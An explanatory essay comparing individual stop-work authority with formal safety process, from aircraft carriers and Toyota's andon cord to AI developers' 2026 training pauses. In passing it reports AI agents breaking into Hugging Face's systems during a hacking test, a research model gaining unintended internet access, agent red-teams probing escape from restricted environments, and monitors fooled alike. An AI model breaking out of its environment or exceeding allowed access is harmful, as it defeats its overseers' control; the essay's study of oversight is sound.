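# Who can stop an AI project: individual judgment and formal process in AI safety

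## What it means to have the authority to stop

Someone working on a hazardous project may notice a warning sign, such as an abnormal pressure reading on an oil rig or an AI system under test accessing a website it should not have been able to reach. They can stop the work, report the sign to someone more senior, or let the work continue. Which of these they are allowed to do, and which they are likely to do, depends on how the organisation has shared out the authority to stop.

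An organisation can assign the authority to stop in two broad ways. One relies on individual judgment. A particular person, or everyone on site, has the right to call a halt, and the organisation trusts them to use it well. The other is process-based governance, in which safety decisions are made through written rules, thresholds, reviews and committees set up beforehand. Most real arrangements mix the two. Factories, airlines and hospitals have decades of experience with this mixture, much more than frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In the summer of 2026, two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had to halt training, hold back a release or withdraw a product, and they worked out part of the procedure as they went.

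### The basic terms

Stop authority is the recognised right of a person or body to halt work at once, without first asking permission. In industry it is called stop-work authority, and any worker may use it to halt a job they think is unsafe. Anyone near an escalator has the same right, because anyone may press the red button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt machines, describes a case in which riders did not use it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The button was marked and within reach, so the right to stop was not enough by itself.

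Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority instead of stopping the work oneself. A cashier who suspects a banknote is forged, for example, might call the manager because the manager may know more. But on a drilling rig or in a training run, the work usually carries on while the person who raised the concern waits for an answer, so a slow reply has the same effect as a decision to continue.

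A veto is the power to block a step that other people want to take. When several people each hold a veto, any one of them can block the step. For example, if a couple own a house together and its sale needs both signatures, either of them can veto the sale. A veto normally prevents something from starting, whereas stop authority interrupts something already under way.

A threshold is a measured result, fixed in advance, that triggers a required response. For example, a nursery might send home any child whose temperature reaches 38 °C, so that staff don't have to argue about whether the child looks ill. AI thresholds are harder to measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can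 plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Crossing the threshold triggers stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI concluded from automated tests and expert assessments that its model Astra had crossed it. Applying the threshold still took considerable judgment, because somebody had to decide what counted as "many" systems and as "hardened". The threshold is part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is an example of a safety framework, a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

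The last element is the restart decision, which determines whether halted work may resume and requires its own evidence. A swimming pool closed because of contaminated water reopens when a laboratory sample comes back clean and the manager accepts the result. If nobody has defined a clean sample beforehand, the pressure to reopen tends to determine the decision.

### Two jobs under the name of human oversight

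Writers on AI use "human oversight" to mean two things. It usually means a person supervising a machine's individual actions while it runs, according to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025). It can also mean a person or body deciding whether a whole project continues. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it broadly enough to cover both, as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of an AI system through monitoring and, when monitoring shows a need, intervention. The interventions it describes range from correcting a single output to halting a process, escalating a decision or redesigning the system.

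In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient affects only that report, while a compliance officer who reads patient reports and orders the developers to retrain the model affects the whole system. The radiologist may have no say in whether the hospital keeps the tool, and the people who do may never look at a scan. A hospital could have a doctor checking every image and still have nobody with the power to take the tool out of service. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

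The older "loop" terms mainly describe the supervision of individual actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three sources: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses help to train the model. These different origins help explain why the phrase is used loosely. It commonly refers to any arrangement in which a person must approve a machine's action, or watches and can interrupt.

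*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by what happens if that person does nothing. When a person is strictly in the loop, the process produces no result without their contribution. A process with a person on the loop runs by default, but that person can prevent, change or override what it does. The same driver can be in the loop for lane changes, if the car needs confirmation before making them, and on the loop for routing, if the car picks a route that the driver can overrule. Emergency braking happens too fast for either, though the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as a separate, anticipatory form of control.

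People who must approve a stream of decisions tend to start rubber-stamping them, while people who only watch lose vigilance, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes both problems worse. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adds that to assess a system properly, a person needs judgment that is at least partly independent of it. Oversight is harder still with an agent, an AI system that takes actions with tools, often over many steps and without approval of each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of every action in a long task impossible by construction. This is close to true by definition, since a system that waited for permission at each step would hardly be an agent, but it means that people who use agents can mostly only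 stop them.

Baum and Laux wrote about systems in operation, but their distinction also applies to whole projects. A release that needs a committee's signature waits until the committee signs, while a training run may be set up to continue unless somebody halts it. An organisation's choice between these defaults can account for much of how cautious it is.

### Where an AI project can halt

An AI project passes through roughly five stages, and halting it means something different at each.

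Halting a training run means suspending the computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its performance. A company that reports a pause in AI training may have halted only some of its runs, and most of its staff may still be at work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

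An internal evaluation is a test that a developer runs on its own model, often to look for dangerous abilities. Halting it means ending the test and cutting the model off from its tools and the network. This stage was mostly harmless with older models, but an agent that can run code may do damage outside the laboratory while the test is still running. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters where frontier models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then examined each workload separately before letting it resume.

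Next, the company's own staff begin to use the model, and halting means withdrawing their access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring based on what it had seen, and restored access in limited form.

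Halting a project at public release means postponing the release. Nobody outside the company loses a service they already had, though customers and investors may complain. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because of its hacking ability, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason.

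Once customers are using a model, a halt takes away something they rely on. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez reports that it restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. A halt at this stage can also be as small as a monitoring system interrupting one customer's task, as can happen with Astra. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex users may then have to review the action, while for software that calls the model directly, the task stops.

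### Four questions to put to any stop

Stops in such different settings can be compared by asking the same four questions about each: who may stop the work, on what evidence, how the stop is carried out, and who decides on restarting. A US rule for offshore oil and gas work, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* subpart, covers all four.

Everyone on the facility, including contractors, may stop the work, and the operator must protect them from reprisal. There must be an "imminent risk or danger", which the rule defines as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives the order to stop must obey immediately, and the person in charge of the job must ensure that the work ends in an orderly and safe way. Work resumes when the one person designated to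 hold "ultimate work authority" determines that the danger is absent or has passed. That decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable. The Code of Federal Regulations treats reporting unsafe conditions as a separate procedure, and filing a report does not itself stop the work.

How to stop deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a halt can itself do harm. An escalator that stops abruptly can throw its riders. In building a legal theory of stopping, Perez explains that a sudden shutdown at a chemical plant may cause the leak the operators wanted to prevent, so trained staff have to close things down in a set order.

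OpenAI's new rule for alerts can be compared with the offshore one. When the company's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary in training or testing, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule settles who may stop and on what evidence, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The company's post is vaguer about restarting. It describes the checks on each workload that followed the Hugging Face incident but does not specify who has the final say.

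A later restart shows why that gap matters. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again in September 2026, after a configuration error gave a research model limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These tests are better evidence than a simple assurance, but the company that wanted to resume training also designed them and judged the results.

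### Missed stops and needless stops

Someone deciding whether to stop work can make two kinds of mistake. One is a missed stop, where work continues when it should have been halted, as with the escalator at Davis station. The other is a needless stop, where safe work is halted, as when a bored teenager presses the escalator's stop button.

Reducing missed stops tends to increase needless ones, and vice versa, because dangerous situations and merely odd ones look alike at the moment of decision. No threshold for stopping eliminates both errors. In a hypothetical example, a monitor gives each of 1,000 test runs a suspicion score, and 10 of the runs are dangerous. A team that pauses every run scoring above 80 might catch 6 of the dangerous runs, miss 4, and interrupt 20 harmless ones. If it lowers the threshold to 50, it might catch 9, miss 1, and interrupt 150 harmless ones.

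Where to draw it depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a warning sign is real, H the harm that a stop would avert, and C the cost of a needless stop. Letting the work run has an expected cost of p × H, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Stopping is the better bet whenever

p > C / (C + H).

If the harm a stop would prevent is 99 times as large as the harm of a needless stop, the break-even probability is 1%. A supervisor who halts work at signs that are exactly that likely to be real will be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still break even. The formula leaves out a lot, including the risks of stopping and the difficulty of estimating the probability, but it explains why a high rate of false alarms is weak evidence that people are stopping too often.

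Safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, and estimates that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers (the computing used to run a model rather than train it). The company also concedes in *Path to Astra* that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems against attack.

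The trade-off is strict only while the quality of the evidence stays the same. A monitor that can better distinguish bad actions from unusual ones can reduce both errors together. OpenAI may have done something like this with its long-running model. IT Brief New Zealand reported in July 2026 that the company's first controls were deliberately conservative and that it later tuned them to cut unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since internal use resumed. But that was the company's own account of several weeks of limited use, and a rare failure could easily take longer to appear.

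Past errors also change how people read the next warning. After many needless stops, a crew may hesitate to call another. Many warnings that came to nothing can lead to what sociologists call normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as ordinary because earlier ones did no harm. Hindsight corrects this poorly because people can see an accident that follows a missed stop, but when a justified stop prevents one, they see only the lost day of production.

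## The arguments for individual authority and for formal process

Since the 1980s, people who study dangerous work have argued about who should weigh the risk of failing to stop when necessary against the risk of stopping needlessly. Some trust the people doing the work, who see trouble first and can react sooner than a manager. Others trust procedures written in advance, because people on the spot are inconsistent and usually want to finish the job. The argument began with nuclear power plants and warships and had spread to AI companies by 2023.

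### Trusting the person on the spot

The best-known evidence for individual authority comes from aircraft carriers. In the 1980s, a team from the University of California, Berkeley, went to sea with the US Navy to learn how young and largely inexperienced crews could launch and land jets on a short, rolling runway with so few disasters. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts write that they had expected a ship run by the book. They found that even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck had "not only the authority but the obligation" to suspend flying when circumstances called for it, without asking a superior. Officers might criticise the decision later, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one for being right.

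One reason was that things on the deck happened too fast for anyone to consult the chain of command. Another was that probably nobody in the Navy knew every task on the ship and how the tasks fitted together. Rochlin and colleagues describe the written procedures as a record of past errors. The manuals recorded which actions had gone badly before but gave sailors little help in choosing the best action.

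The sailors' freedom still depended on a great deal of process. To land, a jet hooks a cable, and crews must set four separate engines for each aircraft's weight and speed. Up to a dozen people around the ship might listen in as the crews did this, ready to react to anything unusual. By April 1987 one carrier, the Enterprise, had completed 250,000 such landings without a recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. When budget cuts shortened another ship's preparation by two weeks, the researchers saw the risks to its crew rise.

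It is hard to say how much of the US Navy's safety record comes from letting sailors stop the work. The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, but in that time it also introduced angled decks and better landing aids, and the totals are not adjusted for how much it flew. All the ships the Berkeley team observed had the rule, so the team could not compare them with ships that didn't.

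Researchers came to call organisations like these high-reliability organisations because they do hazardous work with unusually few accidents. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) turned the research into advice for other organisations. One of their principles is deference to expertise, which means that decisions should move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. They distinguish expertise from length of service, because someone can repeat the same experience for years and learn little.

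Their main example is a fire that a crew lit in New Mexico in May 2000 to clear 300 acres of hazardous land. By 3 a.m. it was burning more fiercely than they had expected, and most of the crew had gone home exhausted. The man in charge called the regional dispatch centre to ask for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher said he would have to wait for his supervisor, who came in at seven. At 7:30 the two sides were arguing about whether anyone could send a crew before the fire had officially escaped. The new crew arrived at eleven, and the fire escaped at one. Two days later, high winds drove it towards the town of Los Alamos, where it burned down 235 homes.

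Weick and Sutcliffe blame a dispatcher who deferred to his boss when he should have deferred to the man looking at the fire. That seems right about this fire, but they chose the example knowing how it ended. A dispatcher who sent a crew to everyone who asked might have had none left for the worst fire of the night. Weick and Sutcliffe also suggest that people may have deferred too much after Paul Gleason, a legendary firefighter, took over. Others may have paid less attention to what they were seeing, assuming he would spot anything important.

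### Deciding in advance

The case for process begins with doubts about expert judgment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition was excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to identify where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

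Some nurses in newborn intensive care units met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. A stock trader's environment isn't regular enough, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. The trader may feel just as sure as the nurse. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy. Kahneman had learned this while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, when he kept feeling that he could predict how each would do even after the results showed that his forecasts were almost worthless.

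People who have to decide whether to stop dangerous work are often in a position closer to the trader's. A sailor on a carrier can watch more than a hundred landings on a busy day and learn what a normal one looks like, but reactor meltdowns are too rare for anyone to learn from practice. Kahneman and Klein accept that real experts can recognise an abnormal situation, but people have no reliable way to tell their good intuitions from their bad ones. This would favour letting experienced staff halt work because something looks wrong, while requiring more than their confidence before it restarts.

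Formal process is also more consistent. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Goldberg, built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the models almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated, even though they contained only the clinicians' own habits, applied the same way every time. A later review by Grove and colleagues of 136 comparisons, most of them in psychology and medicine, found that formulas did better than human judgment in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in 8.

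These were mostly predictions of noisy outcomes, such as how long a patient would stay in a psychiatric hospital. They are good evidence for thresholds where many similar cases have already occurred, but much weaker evidence about a new hazard, because someone has to choose what goes into the formula.

A decision made in advance is also less exposed to pressure. Someone who books a taxi home before a party doesn't have to judge, after four drinks, whether they are fit to drive. Likewise, an organisation that sets a threshold before work begins makes the choice before anyone faces a deadline. Weick and Sutcliffe note how hard it is to see reasons against starting a fire when twenty people are standing ready to light it.

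Rules also make it easier to hold people accountable. If a plant's procedure requires a shutdown above a certain pressure and the crew carries on, an inspector can see from the log that they broke the procedure. If it only requires good judgment, the inspector has to argue about what seemed reasonable at the time.

But people can follow a procedure perfectly and still get the wrong answer. Before the New Mexico fire, the man in charge of the burn rated its complexity using the wrong scale, one posted online that gave the hardest items a score of 3. The correct scale gave them 5, which would have raised the burn's overall rating from "low to moderate" complexity to "moderate to high". He was not qualified to run a high-complexity burn. He had also done the ratings weeks earlier, and policy did not require anyone to repeat them on the day of the burn.

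The safety researchers Andrew Hale and David Borys reviewed the literature on safety rules in 2013 and found two models. In the first, experts write the rules, workers comply, and managers treat any deviation as an error to eliminate. In the second, rules grow out of how skilled people do the job, and knowing how to adapt them is part of the skill. A pilot's checklist before take-off fits the first model because the task hardly changes from one flight to the next. Firefighting is closer to the second. Most organisations need some of each, along with a way for workers to report that a rule no longer fits, so that the organisation can change it before people start ignoring it.

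### What a stop costs the person who calls it

Giving people the right to stop work does little if using it is bad for them. Suppose a needless stop costs a company 1 million and an accident would cost it 1 billion. By the formula in the previous section, stopping pays whenever the chance of an accident is above

1 million / (1 million + 1 billion) ≈ 0.1%.

The worker who has to make the call faces different costs. A needless stop might mean an angry supervisor and a reputation for being nervous. An accident would be much worse for the worker, but not a thousand times worse, partly because many other people would share the blame. If the worker loses 1 unit for a needless stop and 10 for an accident, then stopping is worth it to them only above

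1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9%.

When the chance of an accident is between 0.1% and 9%, the company would want the work to stop, but the worker, who knows more than anyone about the hazard, would be better off staying quiet. At a 5% chance, for example, carrying on costs the company 50 million on average, while stopping costs it less than 1 million.

The company could try to close the gap by punishing people more severely for accidents. To bring the worker's threshold down to 0.1%, it would have to raise the penalty from 10 units to 1,000, which is probably impossible and would give everybody a strong reason to hide mistakes. Alternatively, it could reduce the worker's loss for a needless stop from 1 unit to 0.01, which the Navy's policy on the flight deck comes close to doing. Removing the loss altogether would go too far on these numbers, because the worker would then call a stop at the slightest doubt.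 This may be one reason why it helps that officers can still review and criticise a sailor's decision.

The same problem affects people who apply rules. A manager whose bonus depends on meeting a schedule has a reason to find that a reading fell just short of the threshold. A written rule makes such bias more visible but doesn't remove the temptation.

### How many people should have to agree

An organisation also has to decide whether one worried person is enough to stop the work. For example, ten people might watch an operation, each independently noticing a real hazard 60% of the time and raising a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no hazard. If any one of them can stop the work, the group misses a real hazard only when all ten miss it, which happens about 0.01% of the time (0.4¹⁰). But the group also halts safe work whenever anyone raises a false alarm, which happens about 40%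 of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

| People who must agree | Real hazards caught | Safe work halted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 40% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 6 | 63% | almost never |

Requiring a second person to agree to a stop prevents most needless stops and very few necessary ones. If a majority of six people must agree, the group is hardly better at catching hazards than a single observer.

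If a needless stop costs 1 million and an accident costs 1 billion, requiring two people to agree to a stop is cheaper than letting any one person stop the work, unless a real hazard is present more than about one time in six. Below that rate, the one-person rule causes so many extra false alarms that they cost more than the few additional accidents it prevents. This assumes that finding a second person takes no time. On a flight deck, the aircraft may crash before a second person is found, so a single sailor's word has to be enough.

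The example also depends heavily on the observers being independent. If all ten judge alike, because they look at the same faulty gauge or had the same training, either all raise the alarm or none do. Whichever voting rule the organisation picks, they catch 60% of hazards and halt safe work 5% of the time, the same as one person would. If they judge alike half the time and independently the other half, letting any one of them stop the work catches about 80% of hazards.

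Engineers call the equivalent problem in machines a common-cause failure. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. An AI company could make a similar mistake by using ten copies of the same model to monitor an agent, since a trick that fools one copy will often fool the others.

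The 40% figure illustrates what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any member of a group can take an action alone, and each acts on their own honest estimate of its value, the group will take it too often, because the person who most overestimates its value decides for everyone. Larger groups make this worse. With 100 observers like the ones above, at least one would halt safe work more than 99% of the time.

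Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg were mostly concerned with irreversible actions, such as publishing dangerous research. They recommend that people who can each act alone take the others' views into account, for example by discussing the decision or voting. The same reasoning applies when any one person can block something, but mistakes then usually do less harm. If one of ten engineers wrongly halts a training run, the company loses some time but can start again. If one of ten companies wrongly decides that a model is safe to release, the others may be unable to undo the harm. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better argument against letting one person start something dangerous than against letting one person stop it.

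It also assumes that people act on what they believe. At Davis station, none of the riders stopped the escalator, though any of them could have. When everyone expects someone else to act, adding observers may not lead to more stops.

### Systems that are complex and fast

Some systems seem to need both local judgment and central control. The sociologist Charles Perrow drew attention to this after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, explains that he classified systems by two properties. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily understand. It is tightly coupled if a failure in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack to absorb it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can cover for one who is ill. A dam is tightly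 coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that occasional serious accidents are unavoidable in such systems.

At Three Mile Island, four things failed together. Operators could easily have handled any one of them, but the combination gave them misleading readings. They followed their training and made the accident worse. More than half of the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not noticed what the others had missed.

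Perrow's dilemma is that such a plant needs both central control and local discretion. It needs central control because it is tightly coupled, so the response has to be immediate, and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But the plant is also complex, and only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of several small failures interacting. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once. He thought society should give up the most dangerous of these systems, scale them back, or redesign them to be simpler and more forgiving.

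Dulac and colleagues argue that aircraft carriers, which combine a strict hierarchy with a great deal of freedom on deck, are not a counterexample to Perrow's argument because they were never the kind of system he had in mind. The Berkeley team visited in peacetime, when a crew's main purpose was to train safely and it could delay or divert aircraft in bad conditions. The only decision a junior sailor could make was to abort a landing. Karlene Roberts, one of the original researchers, later conceded in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units they had studied did not necessarily represent the wider organisations.

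Dulac and colleagues also warn that sensible local decisions can combine to cause a disaster. They cite the ferry accident at Zeebrugge in Belgium, where the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable made choices without knowing how those choices interacted, so no single worker could have seen the whole danger.

This is a strong argument against letting everyone improvise, but it is weaker against stop authority, because most proposals would give people only the power the sailors had, which was to halt something and let others work out what to do next. The objection matters more where halting is dangerous. At a chemical plant, for example, a worker who shuts one valve without telling anyone could cause an accident.

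The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a different objection. He compared accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system with both theories and, according to *Accidents, Normal*, found that the high-reliability theory did not fit them well. Groups within the military protected their own interests, so training was often ineffective and people failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons. This objection applies to committees as much as to individuals, because committee members have interests too.

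Sagan also argued that backup systems and safety devices can do more harm than good. Dulac and colleagues give the example of a Michigan reactor where, in 1966, a piece of metal added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Extra reviewers can fail similarly if each checks less carefully because the others are there.

Dulac and colleagues think both sides of the debate rely too heavily on redundancy, when engineers can often remove a hazard or loosen the connections between parts. They point out that air traffic control is safe partly because controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to have time to correct a mistake. Extra time eases Perrow's dilemma, because a person who notices a problem can consult others before it spreads.

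### The argument reaches AI companies

In 2023, an essay on an online forum for AI safety researchers discussed a plan for AI companies to carefully use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. Its author argued that the plan would be hard to carry out because it needed organisations that were truly prepared to stop. Everyone with power in such a company would have to treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs, including engineers who had no formal authority but could take their ideas to a competitor.

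A reader of the essay pointed out that some industries let any employee halt unsafe work, and wondered whether top AI labs could do something similar. Someone replied that this was their dream but still several steps away. The discussion also covered a process-based German guideline, under which developers should list in advance the situations in which they would shut a system down, who would do it, and what harm the shutdown might cause.

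Later that year, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out a fuller version of the process approach for models already in use, borrowing from how companies respond to cyberattacks. Before anything goes wrong, a developer should decide what would trigger a response, who has the authority to order it, and what customers will use in the meantime. The developer should also have milder options than a complete shutdown, such as blocking certain users or limiting how many requests each can make, because a company that can only switch a model off for everyone has a strong reason to hesitate.

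They illustrate this with an imaginary company that lets customers send its model more requests per hour. Customers use the extra capacity to build agents, and journalists discover that some of these agents are helping to destabilise a small country's government. The manager of the security team calls an emergency meeting, and the company follows its existing plan for this kind of misuse. It restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, then lifts it several months later after adding other safeguards. Even this process depends on individuals, because the journalists have to notice the misuse and the manager has to decide that it is serious.

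O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not want to use such a plan. Withdrawing a model can damage a company's finances and reputation, and a competitor that takes fewer precautions may get ahead. The company faces the worker's incentive problem on a larger scale. If a needless stop costs it 1 million and it would bear only 50 million of the damage from a 1 billion accident, stopping is in its financial interest only when the risk of an accident is above about 2%. For society, the threshold is still 0.1%. Putting the company's threshold in writing doesn't help if the company considered only its own losses when setting it.

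AI agents are also an awkward case for Perrow's dilemma, because they can act faster than a committee can meet and their developers cannot fully predict what they will do. Staff who watch them every day may become good at recognising odd behaviour, as the nurses did with infections. But they have had little chance to learn which kinds lead to a catastrophe, so their feeling that a run is safe deserves less trust than their feeling that something is wrong. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts suits this difference, because it doesn't let staff continue just because a run feels safe.

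Sutcliffe, who did much to promote deference to expertise, doesn't think front-line authority is sufficient. Asked about the tension between front-line authority and control from above in an interview for AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, she said it takes "a combination of top-down and bottom-up". For AI, either kind of authority works only while the developer controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their plan for this reason. Once people are running a downloaded model on their own computers, neither a worried engineer nor a committee at the company that made it can withdraw it.

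## Factories and oil rigs: when every worker may stop the job

Toyota's car factories have the best-known civilian version of the flight-deck rule. A rope hangs above the assembly lines, and any worker who notices a problem may pull it. The rope lights a lamp, so Toyota calls the system andon, from the Japanese for a paper lantern. Oil, gas and construction companies rely on stop-work authority, which usually comes with a written promise not to retaliate against workers who use it. Andon mainly protects the quality of the cars, while stop-work authority mainly protects people, but both fail if workers don't feel able to use them.

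### What happens when a Toyota worker pulls the cord

John Shook's *How NUMMI Changed Its Culture* (2009) traces the idea to a loom that Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, built before Toyota made cars. The loom stopped itself when a thread broke, and a signal popped up to alert the worker, so one person could mind several dozen looms.

On a car assembly line, each worker has a fixed set of tasks to do on every car, often in about a minute. If a seatbelt bolt won't screw in properly, the worker pulls a cord, which sounds an alarm and lights up her station's number on a large board. Her team leader sees the number and hurries over to help while the line keeps moving.

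The worker and the leader have perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to fix the bolt, according to the consultant Mark Graban, who draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026). If they fix it in time, the leader pulls the cord again, the light returns to green and the line never stops. If they don't, the line stops at the next "fixed position", the point at which everyone has finished one complete job.

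Toyota gave two reasons for the delay in a 1992 booklet, which Graban quotes in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). The delay gives the supervisor time to solve the problem, and it keeps the workstations in step if the line stops. It also means that nobody has to stop halfway through tightening a bolt, which could create a second fault while people are dealing with the first.

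Even when one segment of the line stops, most of the factory keeps working. Toyota divides a long line into segments and keeps a small stock of cars between them, no more than about ten minutes' work in total, so the next segment can draw on that stock for a while. Restarting is simple but not instant, because an alarm first tells everyone that the line is about to move, and the workers then need time to get back into rhythm.

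According to Toyota, pulling the andon cord stops the line only if the team can't fix the problem in time. Many people believe that one pull stops the whole factory at once, and Toyota has encouraged that belief. Toyota UK's *Andon* says that the alert "automatically halts production". When a reader pointed out that Toyota's Kentucky plant described something different, the company gave this explanation and said that both descriptions were essentially correct.

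Because of the delay, the plant can afford to let everyone pull the cord. Stopping a line that builds a popular model can cost about $10,000 a minute in lost profit. If workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week and every pull stopped the line for a minute, the plant would lose $20 million a week. With the delay, a needless pull usually takes a few seconds of a team leader's time.

A worker who pulls the cord also doesn't have to prove anything is wrong. If nobody resolves the problem, the line stops. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts has the same default, though its staff have far longer to investigate, and an agent can do a lot in half an hour.

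### Why some workers leave the cord alone

In 2007, workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, according to BBC News' *The triumph of lean production* (2007). At Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, workers pulled theirs twice a week. The BBC attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between workers and managers.

Toyota's figure of 2,000 pulls a week is uncertain. Gemba Academy, a training company, took a much higher one from the Kentucky plant's virtual tour, 5,000 pulls a day in a plant building 2,000 vehicles a day. That is 2.5 pulls per vehicle, whereas 2,000 pulls a week would be about 0.2 at the same rate of production over five days. The two figures may come from different years or count different things, since workers also pull the cord when they run short of parts. But on either figure, Toyota's workers pulled the cord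 at least a thousand times as often as Ford's, and it's hard to believe that Ford had only a thousandth as many problems.

Ford had tried to copy more of Toyota's system than the cord. Liker told Graban that the company worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years and created team leaders at Dearborn to respond when workers pulled the cord. Ford's finance department then said it would compare the plant with a sister plant that had no team leaders, and might abolish the job if its value wasn't proven. The job disappeared, and Liker thinks the scheme would have worked with more time, though he admits he can't prove it.

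This is probably the most important difference between the two companies. Graban explains in Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) that Toyota expects its workers to pull the cord whenever there is a problem, and that a team leader is supposed to arrive quickly, often before the line needs to stop. Liker and Meier advise companies not to introduce the system until they have people who can respond like this. A company that installs cords without hiring anyone to respond saves a lot of money, but its workers soon learn that pulling one brings either nobody or an angry supervisor. Graban has seen hospitals set up a "stop the line" scheme for patient safety that sent staff to an email inbox or voicemail.

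Shook saw what happens without a team leader at a plant near Detroit in 1995. A worker fitted the wrong part to a car and realised his mistake just after the car had left his station. A red button about 30 paces away would have shut down the entire line immediately. He didn't press it, and as far as Shook knows, nobody else ever found out about the mistake. This worker had more power to stop the line than anyone at Toyota, because his button stopped everything at once. That was part of the problem, since he couldn't ask for help without causing a major disruption and drawing attention to his error.

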